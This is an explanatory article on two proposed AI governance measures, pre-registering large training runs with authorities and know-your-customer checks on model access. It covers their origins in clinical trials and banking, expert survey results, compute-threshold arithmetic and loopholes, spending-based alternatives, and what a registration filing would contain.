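# Pre-registration of large AI training runs and know-your-customer rules for model access

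## What the two commitments are and where they came from

Pre-registration of large training runs and know-your-customer (KYC) checks on access to AI models are two safety measures that researchers and companies have proposed for frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable. In pre-registration, a developer files the details of a planned training run with a public authority before starting it. KYC checks require a developer to establish who is asking for access to a powerful model, who controls that customer and what the customer wants the model for, and to keep this information up to date. A company can adopt either practice voluntarily, and a government can require either by law. The term "pre-registration" comes from medical research and "know-your-customer" from banking, and both changed meaning when they were applied to AI.

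### From training run to customer

Developers create a frontier model through a training run, in which thousands of chips spend months processing enormous amounts of text, code and images to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Engineers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one multiplication. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and the later GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. A frontier run uses a large share of a company's computing power. Writing in 2024, Belfield thought only a few companies could do one, and only once or twice a year.

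Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that developers use models internally and test them with paid crowdworkers well before wide release. They add that a company might never release a model, and instead sell intellectual property that the model helped create.

If the developer does release the model, it can put it behind a chatbot or app, or sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Either way, the model stays on computers the developer controls, so the developer can see which account sent a request and can close that account. If the developer instead publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and the developer can no longer check who uses it. In February 2023, Meta limited access to the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied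 for them. Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted copies on several websites within a week.

Pre-registration comes at the start of this sequence, before the model exists, while KYC comes near the end, when someone outside asks to use it.

The argument for registering training runs in advance is that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then a thief may already have the weights. Belfield therefore uses the amount of computation, which a developer knows before training, as a proxy for danger. But the authority then receives only a plan, which it cannot test for dangerous capabilities. A customer check comes late enough for the developer to have tested the model, but it protects only against people who seek access through official channels. It offers no protection during internal deployment, when the only user is the developer.

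Two other proposals closely resemble these commitments but differ in timing or in whom they check. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) proposes that governments keep a database of frontier models, but developers would file before public deployment, when the training run is already over. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, describes customer checks by compute providers, the companies that rent out chips and data centres. Those checks cover the people training models, whereas a frontier developer's KYC commitment covers the people using them.

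### Pre-registration: a public record became a confidential notice

*Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments* defines a preregistration in science as a permanent public record of a study's design and analysis plan, which researchers write before they collect any data. Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their hypothesis after seeing the results or reporting only the favorable outcomes.

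ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration*, an editorial by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, gave medical researchers a strong reason to pre-register their trials. It announced that 11 journals would consider a clinical trial for publication only if its investigators had entered it in a public registry by the time they enrolled the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolment after 1 July 2005. The entry had to state the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcomes, the target number of subjects and the source of funds, among other things. A company could no longer hide the existence of a trial whose results disappointed, and readers could compare the published paper with the plan. The editors expected sponsors to complain of bureaucratic delay and of rivals reading their research plans, but argued that greater public confidence in research would make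 up for these drawbacks.

The committee has not relaxed its policy since. Under the current rules, in ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, registry entries do not count if the public cannot read them, including those for medical devices whose details stay in a "lock box" until the device is approved. Registering a trial retrospectively serves none of the policy's purposes, and ethics committee approval is no substitute for registration.

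Proposals for AI also call for registration before training begins, but usually as a confidential notice to a government, as in the registry that the developer Anthropic suggested in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues would have regulators collect only clearly necessary information and show it to few people, because details of a frontier model are worth stealing. The medical editors rejected commercial secrecy as a reason to keep registrations private, but AI proposals have mostly accepted it and added national security as a second reason. A confidential notice would not count as registration under the editors' standard.

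A trial registry works because outsiders can compare the plan with the outcome. If the filing is secret, only the authority can notice that a developer has left something out, and it needs the staff and access to do so. The journals also controlled publication, which researchers badly wanted. AI has no such gatekeeper, and the proposals are attempts to create one. Belfield would make access to large numbers of advanced chips depend on compliance, while McKernon and colleagues would require businesses that use frontier models to verify that the models are on the register.

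Pre-registration of training runs, which "advance notice" would describe better, is closer to industrial registration than to the registration of clinical trials. McKernon and colleagues cite the European Union's REACH regulation and the US Federal Select Agent program. Under REACH, suppliers must register chemicals that they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. Under the US program, organisations that handle listed dangerous substances disclose who has access to them and how they secure them, and inspectors confirm the answers. Advocates of registering training runs have roughly the same arrangement in mind, with a quantity that triggers the duty to register, a state body that receives the filing, and inspections to check it.

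### KYC: from ethical principle to legal duty

Banks adopted know-your-customer (KYC) practices to combat money laundering, which is the passing of criminal income through legitimate accounts to hide its origin. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 concerned transactions more than people, and led to rules that made banks keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. The norm of identifying customers came later. The Basel Committee's *Prevention of criminal use of the banking system* (1988), a statement from an international group of banking supervisors, encouraged banks to identify everyone who did business with them. By its own description, it was a set of ethical principles and "not a legal document".

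From April 1996, American banks had to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, including any that were out of character for the customer, according to *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules* (Murphy, 2001), a background paper for the US Congress. A bank can hardly recognise such transactions without knowing what is normal for the customer. In December 1998 the Federal Reserve (1998) and other regulators therefore proposed that every bank run a formal programme to establish customers' identities and sources of funds, predict their transactions, and watch for departures from those predictions. "Customer" included the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the account.

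One agency alone received 254,394 comments on the proposal, by Murphy's account, and the overwhelming majority were strongly opposed. According to the withdrawal notice from the OCC, the regulator of national banks, most of the comments concerned the privacy of the information that banks would hold, and many others concerned the burden on banks. The regulators dropped the proposal in March 1999. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which ordered the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying bank customers.

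In the failed proposal, the Federal Reserve observed that banks with good programmes had trouble persuading customers to answer questions that other banks did not ask, and that a common legal duty would remove this difficulty. The argument applies directly to AI, because a developer that demands documents while its competitors ask only for an email address has the same difficulty.

The analogy with banking holds in outline. A bank looks for transactions that do not fit what it knows about the customer, and an AI developer would do the same with requests. BlueDot Impact contrasts two customers who ask a model to find weaknesses in a bank's systems: a genuine security firm that wants to fix them, and an unknown entity in North Korea.

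In AI, though, people use the term loosely. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for companies that build products on its models, advises under the heading "Know your customer" that users should generally have to register and log in. When OpenAI began verifying organisations that use its API, a consultant interviewed by IT Brew (2025) compared this to the KYC rules for cryptocurrency. A login establishes that an account exists, while identity verification tests whether the person behind it is who they claim to be. Banks doing KYC also ask who owns the customer and what activity would be normal for it, and then continue to monitor it.

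### What experts said in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) included both ideas in an early survey of which safety practices had wide support. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, and 51 of the 92 invited experts responded. They rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The term meant companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that aim to build artificial general intelligence, which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

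The statement on pre-registration was that labs "should register upcoming training runs above a certain size" with "an appropriate state ...". The statement on customers was that labs should conduct know-your-customer (KYC) screenings "before giving people the ability to ...". The table shows the results alongside three related items.

| What labs should do | Mean | Agreed | Disagreed | Respondents |
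|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs | 1.72 | 96.1% | 2.0% | 51 |
| Assess risks before training powerful models | 1.65 | 94.1% | 5.9% | 51 |
| Screen customers (KYC) | 1.35 | 86.8% | 0% | 38 |
| Pre-register large training runs | 1.06 | 78.4% | 9.8% | 51 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.90 | 72.5% | 9.8% | 51 |

The mean over all 50 statements was 1.39, so support for KYC was about average and support for pre-registration was clearly below average, though still on the side of "somewhat agree". Pre-registration had the least support of the statements about model development. Schuett and colleagues guessed that respondents were unsure which state actor would be appropriate, which the researchers had deliberately left open.

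That may be part of the explanation, and it fits the low score for notifying a state actor before deployment. It fits badly with the item on accidents, which also mentioned "appropriate state actors" without naming any but was among the most popular on the list. The timing was not the obstacle, since respondents strongly supported assessing risks before training. Perhaps they were more willing to tell a government about accidents than about plans. Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons, so this too is a guess.

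Lab employees supported pre-registration least, with a mean of 0.87, compared with 1.00 for people in civil society and 1.64 for academics. This is a little surprising because lab employees agreed most with the list as a whole. But the comparison includes 25 people from labs and about a dozen in each of the other groups, and no difference between sectors on any single item was statistically significant.

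The survey is best read as a record of what a small circle of people thought in the spring of 2023. Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite, say they probably favoured experts they already knew, and could not control who replied. About half the respondents worked for the companies in question. The KYC item received 38 answers because it was optional. The researchers deliberately kept the wording abstract and set no date by which labs should act, and they suspect that this raised agreement on all the items. For example, "screenings" was easy to agree with because it could mean a login page or a passport check. One respondent made a more detailed proposal, that labs register the computation, training data and number of parameters of each large run.

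### Commitment, notification, licence

"Labs should register" can mean three quite different things, depending on who can compel whom.

A company that makes a voluntary commitment decides what the commitment covers and can revise or abandon it. Outsiders can complain, but a regulator cannot punish the company for breaking the commitment unless some other law applies. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at frontier developers, regard self-regulation as an important first step that will probably not be enough for frontier models.

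A notification duty legally requires the developer to tell the authority about a run or model that meets the legal criterion. The authority can penalise silence or false statements, but it cannot stop the run merely because it objects to what the developer reports. McKernon and colleagues design their registry on this principle. They set fines for failing to register as a percentage of annual turnover and include an explicit rule that registration must not become licensing.

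Under a licensing system, a developer may not begin training until the authority approves. *Certified Safe* (2024) sketches such a system, in which a developer applies to an agency before training and submits the model's full architecture, its training data and the precise number of operations it intends to use. A notification could include much of the same information, but the developer would not have to wait for approval.

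Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. In 2023 they warned that licensing the systems of the day could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also doubted that licensing deployment alone would be enough, because models could be stolen or used internally. Belfield describes requirements that grow stricter in stages. Companies first notify the government of a planned run, later they must submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and in time regulators might have to approve it, as they do rocket launches. Somebody who opposes licensing could see this progression as a reason to resist even the notification requirement, however little it costs companies.

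Customer checks also range from commitments, such as the Basel principles of 1988, to legal duties, such as suspicious-transaction reports. Licensing backs the legal duty, because a bank needs authorisation to operate and supervisors can revoke it, as Anderljung and colleagues note of the European Union. An AI developer that only promises to screen its customers risks no comparable loss.

A notification duty or licensing rule must also specify which training runs it covers, a detail that a promise can leave vague. The 2023 survey drew the line at "a certain size".

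## Which training runs would have to be registered

Most proposals measure the size of a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) the chips perform. Developers would have to register any planned run above a set number, called the compute threshold. Two thresholds recur in laws and policy papers. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order that is no longer in force required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

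As in Belfield's proposal, computation serves as a proxy for danger because a developer must reserve chips and budget for a large run, and so knows the amount of computation before there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call training computation the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk and outsiders can verify it. A 2025 study with the same title, which Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues wrote for the European Commission, adds that a high threshold exempts small developers because computation costs money.

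The correlation comes from scaling laws, under which a language model's errors in predicting text fall by a predictable amount as training computation grows. These laws do not establish that any particular amount of computation is dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research has shown that catastrophic risk becomes likely at 10²⁶ FLOP. Most supporters of a 2024 California bill that used this figure defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

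### The arithmetic

For a language model, a developer can estimate the total from two numbers that it chooses in advance:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training computation can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the computation in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the adjustable weights the model uses for each token), and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, it processes in training. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations the chips perform per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to predict the next token, and about four are used to work out how the parameter should change.

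| Planned model | Calculation | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The word "active" matters because many models send each token through only part of the network. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion of its parameters for each token, training it on the same 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

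Real models fall in the same range. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶.

The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act (2025) let developers use a calculation of this kind or work from the number of chips and how long they run. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer cannot lower its total by switching to less precise arithmetic. The estimate must be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This margin does not affect either model in the table, but a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and crossed the European threshold.

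### What counts as training

The formula describes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large, general collection. Developers then train the model further through fine-tuning, which uses smaller, specially chosen datasets, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. When lawmakers first adopted compute thresholds, the standard view was that pretraining took about 99% of the computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers estimated the later stages' share at 10 to 20%, and that many expected it to rise.

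The share of compute used for training after pretraining can determine whether a run near a threshold has to be registered. Pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under a threshold of 10²⁵. If later training makes up 15% of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold.

The European Commission generally counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including these later stages. It also counts the computation used to produce synthetic data (training material generated by another model), unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count all 100. The total can be large even though generating text takes only the two operations per parameter needed to predict each token. A 300-billion-parameter model that generates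 5 trillion tokens uses about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Compute used for failed work is harder to classify. The Commission excludes exploratory research and discarded experiments with synthetic data because they improve the model only through what the staff learned. Its list of exclusions does not mention runs that crash and restart from an earlier saved copy. One reason to exclude the lost portion is that it has no effect on the final weights. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that discarded branches should still count. It recommends that developers report the compute they actually used, since a company allowed to subtract unnecessary work has an incentive to label more of its work unnecessary.

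The largest gap in the European rules concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Commission's draft counted the teacher's training toward the student's total, as Casper and colleagues recommend, but the final guidelines exclude it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that a distilled model can be up to about ten times smaller than its teacher, and advises regulators to allow for a tenfold saving in computation. A student of the trillion-parameter model in the table might then need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fall below a 10²⁶ threshold.

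This matters less for registration if the same company trained the teacher model, because it would already have registered the larger run and the authority would at least know that a strong model existed. The exclusion does more harm when the teacher belongs to someone else or was just below the registration threshold.

Casper and colleagues would exempt free, openly available models and data from the count, because these give every developer the same starting point. A developer's own recent releases, such as those from the previous six months, might still have to count, because otherwise the developer could publish a half-trained model and restart the count from zero. They would also exempt work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the threshold does not discourage it. Developers would have to justify any exemption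 in an itemised report that others could audit.

It is unsettled how the threshold should apply to some models. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what to do about a model that keeps learning after release, since counting all its later use toward the threshold would soon push almost every model over it. They also imagine that a registered model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a successor below the threshold. They concede that lawmakers could answer such questions, but expect US states to answer them differently, so a model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

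### Splitting one project into several runs

A rule that measured each run separately would be easy to evade. The developer of the trillion-parameter model could train on 10 trillion tokens, save the weights, and call training on the remaining 10 trillion a new run. Each half takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so neither reaches 10²⁶, even though the finished model is the same.

Toner and Fist, summarising workshops held by two Washington research centres, CSET and the Center for a New American Security, expect strict duties tied to computation to give AI developers an incentive to account for that computation creatively. They compare this with banking, where many people and businesses have responded to the $10,000 reporting rule by breaking large transactions into smaller ones.

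To stop developers from avoiding registration by splitting training into several runs, a rule can count all the computation used to produce a model's weights. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that starts from existing weights, or merges several sets of them, must add the computation that went into each set. Developers could also divide the work among subsidiaries. Casper and colleagues would prevent this by treating companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, but their definition would not cover companies that cooperate without an agreement.

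If the count follows the weights and includes every addition, anyone who slightly adjusts a model above the threshold has produced another model above it. Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, at the end of 2024. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining, and no authority would want a filing for each modified version.

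They therefore propose to count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the computation used in the original training, whether in one step or in several. They derive the figure from a scaling law. Measurements of a model's prediction error vary by about 1%, so an improvement must reach about 2% before one can be confident it is real. Under the scaling law, error is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.15, so a 2% reduction requires 14.4% more computation, which they round up to 15%.

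Under the European Commission's looser rule, described in its *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the 300-billion-parameter model, the 15% rule would begin at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the one-third rule at about 9 × 10²⁴. Neither percentage guarantees that smaller changes are harmless. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a technique that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1% of the pretraining computation.

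### How many models are above the thresholds

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, around 20 models appeared to have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, and none was known to exceed 10²⁶. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 models above 10²⁵ and placed two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, above 10²⁶. Another 22 were probably below 10²⁵, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out.

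These counts are uncertain, since Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and calls the one for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Where a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, the researchers often infer the computation from test scores. When tested on models with known figures, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the most capable systems as the least transparent, with developers increasingly withholding parameter counts and dataset sizes, the two numbers that the formula needs.

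Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 estimated how many models will exceed compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total computation available for AI, assumed a share for training, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) based its forecast on investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year.

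| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | about 30 | about 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's come from a cautious and an aggressive scenario. Both forecasts extrapolate from published models that meet Epoch AI's criteria for being notable. A registry's caseload could be higher than forecast because it would also receive filings for runs that fail and models that a company does not release. It could also be lower, because no single government would have authority over every developer and Stanford HAI counted fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024.

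The lower threshold, the European one, no longer covers only frontier models. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete more than 20 such runs a month, each about twice the size of the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

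### Why training size is a weaker guide than it was

The rising number of models above a fixed threshold is a problem because the threshold also becomes a worse guide to which models are dangerous. Developers keep finding designs, data and training methods that achieve the same performance with fewer operations. Over time, the threshold covers more models that are unremarkable by current standards, while the models just below it become more capable.

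Developers can also use computation when somebody runs the model. This is called inference compute, and it does not add to the training total. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. The smaller o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note. Epoch AI thinks o3-mini and the other "mini" models in the series probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would put them below even the European threshold.

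Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who spends 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on each answer can usually get the same performance from a model trained with about one hundredth of the computation. For the trillion-parameter example, that would reduce training from 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 1.2 × 10²⁴, far below both thresholds. Their estimate relies on experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes, and they call for better measurements.

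The user pays for the extra thinking every time, whereas a developer pays for training once. This makes extra thinking less practical for serving millions of customers cheaply, but the expense matters much less to someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as the design of a weapon. The price is also falling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold.

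*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives two more reasons why capability now depends on more than training. Developers add scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and the ability to work in steps. They also compress capable models until they run on ordinary hardware. Ansari surveyed the European, American and British regimes and found none that attaches any duty to inference.

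Counting inference compute toward the threshold, as Pistillo and Villalobos recommend, would be difficult under a rule that applies before training. The developer does not know then how much inference compute customers will use per query, and it can change the limit after release. At most, the developer could declare the largest amount it intends to offer.

None of these critics concludes that training computation is useless. Ansari would keep thresholds as a first screen. Erben and colleagues accept that the correlation has weakened, but still consider computation the best measure available before deployment. They would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time and would not expect it to track a fixed level of capability. Large base models also remain important to the newer methods. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o,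 whose training it estimates at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A 10²⁵ threshold would have alerted the authority to that earlier run, even if the reinforcement learning that greatly improved o1 used comparatively little computation. The threshold would still miss small and distilled models.

### A threshold that moves with the frontier

One response is to define the threshold relative to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. The yearly number above any fixed threshold, by contrast, keeps growing. An authority could plan its staffing around the steadier number.

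If Grok-3 is the largest training run so far, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be a tenth of that, or 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 300-billion-parameter model would no longer have to be registered, but the trillion-parameter model still would. If somebody then trained a model with five times as much compute as Grok-3, the threshold would rise to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the trillion-parameter model would no longer have to be registered either, although it would be no less dangerous than before.

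Which training runs should be registered depends on what registration is for. Toner and Fist distinguish models that push into unknown territory from models above some level of risk. They favour the first definition as more feasible because it directs a government's attention to where new capabilities are likely to appear. Someone who worries mainly about terrorists using a model to make a pathogen would prefer the second, because the pathogen would be just as dangerous after better models came out.

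A moving threshold can work before training if the authority publishes the current figure and developers can rely on it for a fixed period. The authority also needs to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret but a registry would supply. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the top five by training computation when it was released. This definition works for classifying models after release, but a developer cannot know a year in advance where its model will rank.

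### Testing for capability

Computation is only a stand-in for capability, so a law might measure capability directly. Participants in Toner and Fist's workshops discussed using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, as an additional criterion. A test would cover a small model with dangerous skills and exempt a large one without them. It would also work the same way whether the skills came from pretraining, distillation or long thinking.

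Registration before training cannot depend on whether a model has dangerous properties, because there is no model to test yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two other objections to this criterion, which apply even after training. Researchers do not agree on which properties are dangerous or how to measure them. And if finding a dangerous property brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for it, at a time when the public depends on developers to find such properties.

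A test of an existing model could still trigger a duty to register the next one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest something close to this in a note, saying it might be reasonable to regulate any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, though they advise caution. This would help with established developers that improve their models step by step, but it would miss a newcomer's first large run.

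The number of users, another criterion from the workshops, has the same timing problem as a capability test, because a model has no users until somebody deploys it. A company does budget for development costs in advance, however, and Casper and colleagues propose a separate threshold for them alongside the one for computation. A developer can limit its computation by paying people to write training data, or limit its costs by generating the data with a model, but keeping both low is harder.

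### Covering companies by what they spend

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies based on their spending instead of trying to define which models to cover. Regulation would apply to a company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The amount is illustrative, and they say lawmakers could count only spending on computation.

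This avoids most of the disputes over counting, because it makes no difference whether the company spent its money on one run or ten, on a teacher model or a student, or on training or reinforcement learning. Regulators could also look at things that have little to do with any one model, such as whether the company protects its algorithms from theft or screens its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with the supervision of banks, whose products change too quickly for regulators to approve them one at a time.

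A company might try to stay under the spending threshold by splitting its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, any such attempt would be easy to notice. They are less confident about small companies. If dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, a spending threshold will miss the firms that make them, and they admit they have no very good answer to this.

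They also expect a spending threshold to need less frequent updating than one based on models. That seems right for the list of leading companies, which changes slowly, but less so for the dollar amount. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A $1 billion threshold based on computing alone would therefore have missed Anthropic in 2023, even though it was one of the best-known frontier developers. If industry spending keeps growing at anything like this pace, the same threshold will soon cover companies well behind the frontier.

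The test includes planned spending, so it can be applied before training starts. But it identifies companies rather than runs, and a frontier developer carries out many experiments and minor training runs each year. A law requiring developers to register runs would still have to specify which ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies disclose major decisions likely to increase capability substantially, whatever their technical form. That rule is hard to evade by splitting a run, but the developer would be the first to judge which decisions qualify.

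Lawmakers could combine the two approaches, using planned spending to decide who must register and a fairly low compute threshold, counted over the whole history of the weights, to decide which runs those companies must report. The lower threshold would catch many of the distilled and "mini" models that a 10²⁶ threshold misses, while start-ups and academics would have nothing to file. Neither this combination nor any other trigger that a government can apply before training would catch a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, since its plans would show only modest spending and compute.

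## What a registration contains and when it is filed

Once a rule has settled which training runs count, a developer needs to know what to file and by when. Anthropic gave an answer in June 2023, after the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for comments on how to make AI developers accountable. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* proposes that developers register large runs with their home country's government before the runs begin. The bar would be 10²⁶ FLOP or higher, a figure that Anthropic called plausible for the time being. The government would keep the registry confidential, but a company's commitment to register could be public. Anthropic suggested these details:

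- the size of the model
- the type of model, such as one that handles only text or one that also handles images
- the total computing power
- the intended completion date
- a safety plan and risk assessment
- procedures for monitoring the run and for halting it
- the responsible members of staff

A summary at the front of the same document also mentions the computing infrastructure, which the detailed list omits.

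Anthropic reasoned that new abilities tend to appear in new and larger models, so regulators should hear about these models earlier. It regarded computation as a stand-in for capability until better tests exist. It also warned that disclosures about training runs could expose trade secrets and speed up the race between developers, so it wanted mandatory disclosures to be narrowly tailored. As one of the companies that would have to file, Anthropic had its own reasons to prefer a short, confidential form.

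### A longer list

In 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate, and to share with governments the details too sensitive to publish. The commitments do not specify those details. Belfield (2025) suggests eight items in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* Several are missing from Anthropic's detailed list, including the training data, the expected capabilities, the location and ownership of the computing clusters, and the security measures. Belfield leaves out the size of the model and the names of staff.

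Most of the reasons in the table are Belfield's. Those for model size and responsible staff are inferences from how the fields would work.

| Field | List | What an authority could do with it | Why a developer might resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size and type | 2023 | Check the declared compute; prepare suitable tests | Reveals design choices and running costs |
| Total compute | Both | See which legal thresholds the run will cross | Reveals costs and likely performance |
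| Dates | Both (start date only in 2025) | Reserve testing staff; prepare public services | Helps competitors time their own releases |
| Training data | 2025 | Look for biological data and plan tests to match | Reveals valuable datasets; may supply evidence for copyright lawsuits |
| Expected capabilities and risks | Both (expected capabilities only in 2025) | Prepare defences; compare forecast and result | Reveals performance before launch |
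| Monitoring during training | Both (halting procedures only in 2023) | Check that the developer ran the tests it promised | May point attackers to weaknesses |
| Cluster location, owner and power source | 2025 | Look for undeclared runs; help protect the site | Reveals costs and a target for attack |
| Security measures | 2025 | Judge the risk of theft; offer help | A leaked description would help a thief |
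| Evaluators, their resources and their time | 2025 | Question a rushed or purely internal evaluation | Little reason, since companies usually publish this later |
| Responsible staff | 2023 | Reach someone who can answer questions or stop the run | Exposes individuals to blame, spies and recruiters |

A developer may object less if the government asks narrower questions. To plan biological tests, officials need to know whether the training data includes genetic sequences, but they don't need a list of every source. Similarly, Belfield suggests that a company could state publicly that its security is sufficient and tell only the government which of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND it has reached.

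Belfield argues that filing would add little work, because a company planning a frontier run already has all this information. That is convincing for the dates, compute and cluster. A capability forecast that an outsider can check may take more work, since the company has to choose a test and commit to a number.

An authority could check the fields in a registration against one another, because compute, duration, dataset size and expected capability should be in proportion. Belfield expects a mismatch to prompt further questions. Such checks could catch mistakes and careless lies, but a developer could still invent a consistent set of figures.

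### One filing from start to finish

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, decides in November to train a new model. Its managers approve the budget and reserve 50,000 chips, but the government does not yet know about the run. Neither Anthropic nor Belfield specifies how long before the start a company must file, so if the rule required only that Larkfield file "before training", it could wait until the evening before the run. Larkfield files on 1 February for a run that will start on 1 March.

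Larkfield declares a model with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of pretraining data. Pretraining will take 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the company expects to use another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The declared total is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the completion date is 27 May.

An official can check the declared total against the cluster. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 50,000 of them perform 2 × 10¹⁹. The declared total then takes 7.5 million seconds, or 87 days, which matches the dates. If Larkfield had declared only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same chips would have finished in 29 days, and the official would have asked how they were used for the other 58.

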